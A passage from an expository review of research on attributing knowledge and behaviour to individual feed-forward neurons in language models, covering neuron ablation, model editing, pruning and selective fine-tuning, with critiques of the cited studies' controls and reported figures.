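They applied the same procedure to grammar, to find which neurons help BERT choose between "this" or "that" and "these" or "those" before a noun. The search found one neuron for all the plural pairs, and another for 93% of the pairs with "this" and 75% of those with "that". Suppressing the plural neuron made plural words less likely, including words not used in the search, such as "several" and "both". It also made "scattered" less likely. That word isn't grammatically plural but often comes before plural nouns,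 so the neuron seems to reflect both a rule of grammar and which words tend to occur together.

The shifts in probability rarely changed the model's choice. In the test with the largest effect, suppressing the neurons lowered BERT's accuracy from 100% to 94.8%. The method was also unreliable for facts. In results that Niu and colleagues cite from other researchers, it changed the answer as intended in 1.7% to 47.9% of cases, depending on the model and dataset. Niu and colleagues conclude that feed-forward neurons store patterns of word use, not knowledge.

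Part of this dispute is about what counts as knowledge. A neuron that reliably makes "Ottawa" more likely after "the capital of Canada is" contributes to the answer, whether or not we call that knowledge. The neurons can also be relevant despite their small effect on BERT's choices, since other neurons may supply most of the evidence. But the grammar results show that finding a few high-scoring neurons for a fact isn't evidence of a special store for facts. By the same reasoning, finding high-scoring neurons for legal questions isn't evidence of a store of legal knowledge.

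Researchers kept looking for knowledge neurons after this criticism, often with stricter tests. *Identifying Multi-modal Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers via Two-stage Filtering* (2025) extends the search to models that process both images and text. It selects neurons by differences in activation and checks whether suppressing them removes the intended knowledge without affecting other knowledge.

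### Where a fact is and where an edit works

Researchers often check that they have located a fact by editing the model at that place and seeing whether its answer changes. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, point out that a successful edit doesn't show that the place was necessary, or that editing elsewhere would have worked less well. They used causal tracing, which corrupts the prompt and then restores one part of the model at a time to see which part recovers the answer. The layers it identified as important for a fact did not predict where editing worked best.

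Tracing and editing can give different results. Tracing is used to find a place that carries the information in the original model, while an edit only has to introduce a new signal strong enough to override the old one, which may be possible at many places. An edit can also change the answer to one wording of a question without changing the answer to others. Niu and colleagues tested ROME, which edits feed-forward weights and was more than 96% reliable on the wording it targeted. After they used it to change GPT-2 XL's answer for the capital of Canada from Ottawa to Rome, the model still associated Ottawa with Canada when they reversed the question.

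If amplifying some neurons changes a model's legal answers, that is weak evidence that the model normally uses those neurons for law. Even when researchers correctly identify the neurons it uses, those may not be the best place to make a change. Niu and colleagues are more optimistic, arguing that a fuller account of the mechanism, including attention, would help researchers control a model's behavior.

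### Neurons that serve several concepts

A single neuron can also take part in several concepts. In *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025) compared the 30% of units in GPT-2 that were most active on positive film reviews with the 30% most active on negative ones, and found an overlap of more than 60%. Their units are dimensions of a layer's output vector, not feed-forward neurons. They also found that a unit's activations on one concept roughly follow a bell curve, and the curves for different concepts often have different centers.

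They therefore propose assigning a concept to a range of activations instead of to a whole unit. If a unit's activations on a concept have mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the range is

$$[\mu - 2.5\sigma,\ \mu + 2.5\sigma]$$

To remove the concept, they set the unit to zero only when its activation falls inside this range. The table gives the loss of accuracy, in percentage points, for that concept and for the others in the same dataset. AG-News divides news stories into four topics, and DBPedia-14 divides articles into 14 categories.

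| Model and dataset | Whole units: target | Whole units: others | Ranges: target | Ranges: others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, AG-News | 87.1 | 15.5 | 84.9 | 6.3 |
| GPT-2, DBPedia-14 | 81.0 | 15.4 | 78.2 | 1.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, AG-News | 93.4 | 66.0 | 93.5 | 48.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, DBPedia-14 | 99.2 | 91.2 | 98.6 | 66.3 |

Using ranges spared the other concepts to some extent in every row. The damage was fairly specific in GPT-2, which the researchers had fine-tuned for these tasks, but still severe for every concept in Llama, which they had not fine-tuned.

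The width of the ranges may explain some of this. If two concepts have bell curves of equal width whose centers are one standard deviation apart, the range for one covers 93% of the other's activations. If the centers are three standard deviations apart, it still covers 31%. Range masking also changes fewer activations on the other concepts, which would reduce the damage to them even if the ranges had no particular meaning. Setting an equal number of random activations to zero would be a useful control.

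Attribution scores could also be computed separately for each activation range. If a neuron helps with legal questions at high activations and with medical ones at low activations, it may rank high for both domains, and a researcher who deletes shared neurons would discard it. Separate scores would preserve the difference, but only if the ranges are far enough apart on real legal and medical text.

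### Small sets that control one behavior

Some evidence suggests that models don't spread everything out. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that about 100 feed-forward neurons are enough to control whether Llama 3.1 8B chooses a singular or plural verb, and that about 200 reproduce its preference almost perfectly. The model has 458,752 feed-forward neurons, and the researchers count a neuron separately at each token.

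They scored the neurons on 300 pairs of sentences, such as "The parents" and "The parent", and tested the selected sets on 40 new pairs. First they kept only the selected neurons and set all the others to their mean activations. Then they ablated only the selected neurons. With about 200 neurons selected, the first test preserved the model's preference and the second removed nearly all of it. The second result is evidence against an effective backup outside the set, which would have preserved some of the preference.

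The set needed more neurons when they were scored with integrated gradients than with RelP, which multiplies each activation by a modified gradient. RelP treats attention patterns and normalization factors as constants and halves the gradient wherever the model multiplies two changing quantities. In the earlier example of $f = ab$, halving would give each neuron its Shapley value of ½. RelP needs one backward pass, while the version of integrated gradients it was compared with needs ten.

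The task is very narrow, though. The sentences follow a few templates, and the mean activations of the other neurons supply everything the sentences have in common, including the fact that a verb should come next. The selected neurons only have to distinguish singular from plural. A domain such as law requires many such distinctions, so this result doesn't imply that 200 neurons could be enough there.

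Arora, Wu and colleagues also studied two-step questions, such as naming the capital of the state that contains Dallas. For this question they found 257 neurons with high scores, chose 23 with clear descriptions, such as Texas or "say a capital", and sorted them into six groups. Changing the activations of five of the groups altered the model's top answer in the expected way, and suppressing the Texas group made the model name the capitals of other states. Across 50 such questions, scaling a single "say a capital" neuron could switch the top answer from the capital to the state in most cases. This effect was much larger than that of the grammar neurons in BERT, although the researchers chose this neuron for its high score.

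### Neurons for a relation

Facts of the same kind seem to share neurons that other facts depend on less. In *On Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied 12 relations in Llama-2, such as those between a company and its chief executive or a star and its constellation. For each relation, they selected the 3,000 units whose activations best distinguished prompts about it from prompts about the others. In the 7-billion-parameter model, this was 0.36% of the units they scored, which included feed-forward block outputs and both factors of each gated neuron.

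They then set these units to zero and asked the model about 50 new facts for each relation, none of which involved the companies, people or stars used to select the units. Accuracy fell noticeably for most relations, while zeroing 3,000 random units made little difference. Average accuracy on the other relations stayed fairly stable until they zeroed between 3,000 and 10,000 units.

The sets of units for different relations partly overlap. Those for a person's mother and father share 2,053 of their 3,000 units, and those for a person's occupation and position in a sport share 297. Two random sets would share about 11. Removing one relation's units sometimes harmed performance on apparently unrelated relations and sometimes improved it. With only 50 questions per relation, some of these changes may be noise.

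This may not conflict with the failure to separate academic subjects, because the prompts for each relation follow fixed templates and the selected units could be responding to repeated words such as "CEO". That would agree with Armstrong and colleagues' token-based explanation. But removing units found with English prompts also lowered accuracy in most of the other five languages tested, so the units can't all depend on English wording.

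Many facts survived the loss of 3,000 units, and accuracy on people's occupations was still about 20% after the loss of 50,000. The surviving facts tended to be more common in a large public collection of text, which stood in for Llama-2's unpublished training data. This difference in frequency was statistically significant only in the 13-billion-parameter model.

Liu and colleagues also looked at 103 questions, across the 12 relations, that the smaller model answered correctly without the top 1,000 units but not without the top 3,000. When they removed only the additional 2,000 units, the model got 25 of them wrong. For the other 78, removing either group alone left the answer intact, and removing both changed it. Each group may compensate when the other is removed, or removing each may shrink the right answer's lead, with only the combined loss enough to change the top choice. Testing one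 group alone would have missed its contribution to most of these answers.

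## What practical use of the scores shows

A system built on neuron scores can work better for reasons unrelated to the scores' accuracy. Removing neurons may happen to correct a bias toward one answer, and training only a small part of a model may prevent overfitting regardless of which part is trained. To attribute an improvement to the scores, researchers have to rebuild the system with other neurons, such as random ones, the most active ones or those with the largest weights. The replacements should be matched to the originals, as in a fair ablation test, and given the same tuning. DFAMS, the query router described earlier, kept most of its lead on Wikipedia questions when it used random neurons instead.

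### Pruning neurons that score high

In *Detecting and Pruning Prominent but Detrimental Neurons in Large Language Models*, Ali, Katz and colleagues (2025) adapt a model to each dataset by removing neurons with high scores. Pruning usually removes the parts that matter least, but they suspect that some high-scoring neurons produce confident answers through shortcuts, such as linking a keyword to an answer, that fail on a new dataset.

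1. Draw ten training questions at random.
2. Score the neurons with integrated gradients, using the raw score of the model's top answer as the output, whether or not that answer is right.
3. In one layer at a time, set the highest-scoring 5% of neurons to zero, then 10%, and so on up to 40%. Measure accuracy on the ten questions each time.
4. Keep the layer and percentage that work best, and test the pruned model on the dataset's test questions.

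Ali and colleagues describe the method as working without labels, but step 3 needs the right answers to all ten questions. Accuracy rose in all 23 combinations of model and English-language test. These are some of the results:

| Model and test | Intact | Random neurons pruned | High-scoring neurons pruned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 75.2% | 75.2% | 82.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU (exam questions) | 63.5% | 63.5% | 66.8% |
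| Mistral 7B, BoolQ | 86.1% | 86.1% | 87.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, SST5 (five levels of sentiment) | 42.5% | 42.5% | 52.9% |
| Llama 2 7B, Balanced COPA (causes and effects) | 70.8% | 66.0% | 74.4% |

The random control suggests that removing arbitrary neurons doesn't produce the gain. But Ali and colleagues don't say how many random neurons they removed, from which layers, or whether the random sets went through the same search. For Llama 3.1 8B, the search covers 32 layers and eight percentages, or 256 pruned models. The best of 256 randomly pruned models might do better than a typical one.

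The search probably doesn't explain the whole gain, because the gain is stable. On BoolQ, the modified Llama 3.1 8B beat the intact model at every reported percentage from 10% to 40%, and accuracy averaged 82.9% across five different draws of ten questions, with a standard deviation of 0.65 points. But there was no control with neurons ranked by activation or weight. Neurons with large values tend to get high integrated-gradients scores, so a simpler ranking might have worked just as well.

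The gain also doesn't show that the neurons implement shortcuts. Pruning may simply have made the model more or less inclined to answer "yes", an effect Su and colleagues noted on BoolQ. One robustness check is also hard to reconcile with the shortcut explanation. When Ali and colleagues used only BoolQ questions the model had answered correctly, accuracy rose to 85.3%, compared with 79.8% when they used only questions it had got wrong. If the high-scoring neurons were causing the errors, using the wrongly answered questions should have raised accuracy more. And if the model was already right on all ten questions, the search could not have improved accuracy on them, so it is unclear how it found a setting that raised accuracy by ten points.

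The ten questions always came from the same dataset as the test questions, so the results show adaptation to a dataset but don't establish better generalization. To test generalization, one could use BoolQ questions to choose the neurons and then measure accuracy on yes-or-no questions from another source.

### Neurons that help and neurons that hurt

Scores based on the model's own answer can't separate neurons that support right answers from those that support wrong ones. Li and colleagues therefore score each neuron by its contribution to the probability of the correct option, calculated over only the four option letters, so a neuron that makes all four letters more likely by the same factor gets no credit.

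Each neuron is scored on only five questions per task, with each question's options in three different orders, and the results are added up. Any neuron among the 5,000 highest for one question and the 5,000 lowest for another is discarded. Of the rest, the 100 highest-scoring neurons are called "good" and the 100 lowest-scoring "bad". Doubling the activations of good neurons and setting those of bad ones to zero is meant to improve the model, and the reverse is meant to make it worse. The table gives the average relative change in accuracy for LLaMA 2-7B on four tasks, with 100 neurons changed in each case.

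| Neurons changed | Loss when trying to harm | Gain when trying to help |
|---|---|---|
| Good and bad | 51.4% | 16.7% |
| Good only | 42.1% | 14.3% |
| Bad only | 44.6% | 10.8% |
| Best rival attribution method | 34.6% | 8.9% |
| Most active | None (accuracy rose) | 0.0% |
| Random | None (accuracy rose) | 0.7% |

In absolute terms, accuracy fell by about 28 percentage points, to roughly the level of guessing, or rose by about 9.

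Changing an arbitrary 100 neurons isn't enough to produce these effects. The first row has an unfair advantage, because Li and colleagues tried 11 mixtures of good and bad neurons and reported the best. But the good neurons alone, which involved no such choice, still beat the rival method. The activation control is less conclusive than it looks, because zeroing the most active neurons did serious damage in Chen and colleagues' experiments, which picked them separately for each question. Li and colleagues also didn't test neurons ranked by weight, or random neurons matched by layer and activation.

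What the neurons do is less clear. The four tasks are naming entities, identifying phrase types, judging sentiment and commonsense reasoning, all in multiple-choice form. Li and colleagues collected neurons that appeared on more than one task's list and changed 100 of them. This lowered accuracy by 38.5% in LLaMA 2-7B, about three quarters of the loss from changing each task's own neurons. In Baichuan 2-7B it lowered accuracy by 53.0%, compared with 54.2% for each task's own neurons. Much of the effect may therefore come from neurons that affect how well the model chooses an option letter, whatever the subject. Shuffling the options doesn't rule this out, because it only guards against neurons that favor a particular letter. The neurons left after removing the shared ones did mainly affect their own task.

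Whether a neuron is "good" or "bad" also depends on the task, so a neuron that is bad for one task may be needed for another. In LLaMA 2-7B, changes that improved commonsense reasoning could make sentiment classification worse, and vice versa.

### Fine-tuning only selected neurons

In *Consensus-Aligned Neuron Efficient Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Multi-Domain Machine Translation*, Jiang, Song and colleagues (2026) use scores to decide which neurons to train. They want one model that translates well in several domains, so they look for neurons that matter in all of them.

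They first score each neuron with the absolute value of gradient × activation, using the model's loss on a reference translation, and filter out neurons that matter little for translation. They then sort the scores into bins and compute the mutual information between a neuron's bin $i$ and the domain $d$:

$$\mathrm{MI}_j = \sum_{d}\sum_i p(i,d)\,\log\frac{p(i,d)}{p(i)\,p(d)}$$

Finally, they train the 1% of neurons with the highest values and freeze the rest of the model. Some of these "neurons" are dimensions of the feed-forward block's output, because the method also selects columns of the matrix that produces it.

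The first score is an attribution score, whereas mutual information measures how well a neuron's level of importance indicates the domain. A neuron that is equally important in every domain scores zero, even if its importance is always high. With four equally common domains and two levels of importance, a neuron that is important for law and medicine but not for IT or subtitles scores 1 bit, the maximum. The printed rule requires a high value in every domain, although the formula gives only one value per neuron. Splitting the sum by domain wouldn't help, because this neuron gets a quarter of a bit from each. The rule therefore favors neurons whose importance varies between domains, which is nearly the opposite of its stated aim.

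The table gives BLEU scores for Llama 3.1 8B translating from German to English. BLEU measures overlap with a reference translation on a scale from 0 to 100. The averages are over the four domains.

| What was trained | IT | Law | Medical | Subtitles | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 48.1 | 38.3 | 46.4 | 44.4 | 44.3 |
| Whole model | 47.2 | 56.3 | 51.4 | 42.1 | 49.3 |
| Random 1% | 41.7 | 40.6 | 47.7 | 42.6 | 43.2 |
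| 1% chosen by activation (LAPE) | 46.2 | 42.9 | 44.9 | 41.8 | 44.0 |
| Top 1% by importance alone | 46.2 | 40.6 | 44.9 | 41.8 | 43.4 |
| Top 1% by mutual information, without the importance filter | 48.4 | 44.2 | 47.3 | 40.2 | 45.0 |
| Full method | 54.8 | 50.9 | 52.3 | 46.3 | 51.1 |

LAPE, an existing method, selects neurons by how unevenly their activity is spread across domains. Neither LAPE nor random selection improved on the untrained model, so updating just any small set of neurons doesn't produce the gain. Jiang and colleagues didn't include a control that ranked neurons by weight, and they don't say whether the random neurons were spread across layers and matrices in the same way as those selected by attribution score. The latter are concentrated in the lower and middle layers, so the choice of layers could account for part of the gain.

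The gain is weak evidence for gradient × activation in particular, because choosing neurons by importance alone did about as well as choosing them at random. That result needs checking, though, because the row reporting it may contain a copying error. Three of its four figures are identical to LAPE's, and the fourth is identical to the one for random neurons.

Jiang and colleagues also tested domains that they left out of training, and the full method clearly beat random neurons in only one of the two language pairs. From Chinese to English, it scored 18.9 on science and 22.1 on microblogs, compared with 14.2 and 15.0 for random neurons. LoRA, a common method that trains small added matrices, came close, with 17.9 and 21.7. In the other language pair, the full method scored 20.9 on the Koran, and random neurons scored 20.6.

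### Protecting filters in continual learning

Scores can also be used to choose which parts of a network to keep unchanged during later training. A network that learns tasks one after another tends to get worse at the earlier ones. *Shapley Neuron Values for Continual Learning* addresses this by estimating Shapley values after each task, with the sampling method of Ghorbani and Zou, and freezing the top-scoring units. The network can still use the frozen units for later tasks, but training no longer changes them. The units are filters in ResNet-18, an image-recognition network, so the results bear only indirectly on language models.

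The published comparisons are with rival methods, not with freezing random filters, the most active filters or those with the largest weights. One test used CIFAR-100, a set of images in 100 classes, divided into ten tasks. When the network was told which task each image came from, the Shapley method reached 79.8% accuracy, while WSN, which chooses a subnetwork for each task, reached 64.0%. The paper attributes this gap to Shapley-based selection, but WSN also masks individual weights instead of whole filters.

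NFL+ is a closer comparison because it freezes parameters progressively without ranking them. It reached 70.7% in the same test. When the network wasn't told the task, the gap was much smaller. The Shapley method reached 54.7% and NFL+ reached 53.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.45 points for NFL+.

On the larger ImageNet-1k, the paper gives two accuracies for the Shapley method in the same setting, 41.3% and 39.4%. The lower figure matches the average of the accuracies it reports for individual tasks. At 39.4%, the method's lead over NFL+ falls from 2.9 points to 1.0, and it scores below DyTox, which stores old images and reaches 40.2%.

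The reported figures for forgetting are also inconsistent. For CIFAR-100 without task labels, the paper gives an average change of −0.04 in accuracy on earlier tasks, but its task-by-task results imply about −0.30. Accuracy on the first task fell from 90.0% to 33.5%. Part of this fall would occur even without forgetting, because the network has to choose among more classes as it learns more tasks.

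With task labels, the paper reports no forgetting for both WSN and the Shapley method. This doesn't support the scores either, because a task that runs only on its own frozen filters can't be forgotten, even if those filters were chosen at random. Performance collapsed without freezing, which shows that the network needs some protection, but not that Shapley values identify the right filters to protect.

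A faster estimator more than doubled the variation in scores between runs but lowered accuracy only from 54.9% to 54.7%. The top filters may have stayed the same despite the noise, or it may matter little which filters are frozen. Freezing the same number of random filters in each layer would help distinguish these explanations.

### Why a useful score need not be faithful

A score can be good at picking neurons to train even if it is bad at predicting what happens when they are removed. Suppose a neuron has activation $a_j$ and adds $a_jv_j$ to the output $y$ of its feed-forward block. If $L$ is the loss, the gradient for the neuron's output weights is $a_j\,\partial L/\partial y$, so

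$$a_j\frac{\partial L}{\partial a_j} = v_j\cdot\left(a_j\frac{\partial L}{\partial y}\right) = v_j\cdot\frac{\partial L}{\partial v_j}$$

The left side is gradient × activation with a zero baseline. The right side is the neuron's output weights multiplied by their gradient. Unless $v_j$ is unusually long, a high score means that these weights have a large gradient, so ordinary gradient descent will change them quickly. Some optimizers rescale the gradients, which weakens the link between the score and how quickly the weights change. The weights may change quickly even if another part of the model would compensate for the neuron's removal.

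Jiang and colleagues found that their selected neurons changed more during fine-tuning than random ones did, and took this as a sign that the selected neurons were relevant to translation. But a selection rule that favors large gradients would tend to produce the same pattern regardless of where the model stores domain knowledge. Ease of training may not explain all of their method's gain, though, because the neurons with the highest importance scores should also be easy to train, and training them didn't help if the ablation figures are correct.

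Pruning and freezing can also be useful even if the scores aren't faithful. Pruning might help by correcting a bias toward certain answers, and freezing might work with many different sets of filters. Hase and colleagues similarly found that locating where a model stores a fact doesn't reliably show where to edit it.

### What a well-controlled gain would show

Suppose that, with the same tuning for every set, the selected neurons outperform random neurons from the same layers with similar activations, neurons ranked by activation, and neurons ranked by weight. If the advantage also holds on a new dataset, neither the size of the set nor a lucky search could explain it, so the ranking would have to reflect a real property of the model.

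Li and colleagues come closest to meeting this standard. They measured the effects on questions that they hadn't used for scoring, and their scores correctly predicted whether accuracy would rise or fall. Zeroing the good neurons lowered accuracy and doubling them raised it, while the same changes to the bad neurons had the opposite effects. A score that only found sensitive neurons wouldn't predict the direction. These results are direct evidence that the scores are faithful for these interventions, but they come from multiple-choice tests, and Li and colleagues didn't try the same neurons on a second dataset for each task.

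The Chinese translation results add some evidence of transfer, but they don't show whether the ranking reflects knowledge of the domains or ease of training. Jiang and colleagues could test this by ablating selected neurons in the original model, such as those that score much higher on law than on medicine, and measuring its translations in each domain. If legal translation became much worse and medical translation didn't, the scores would be faithful as well as useful. If neither changed much, ease of training would be the more likely explanation.
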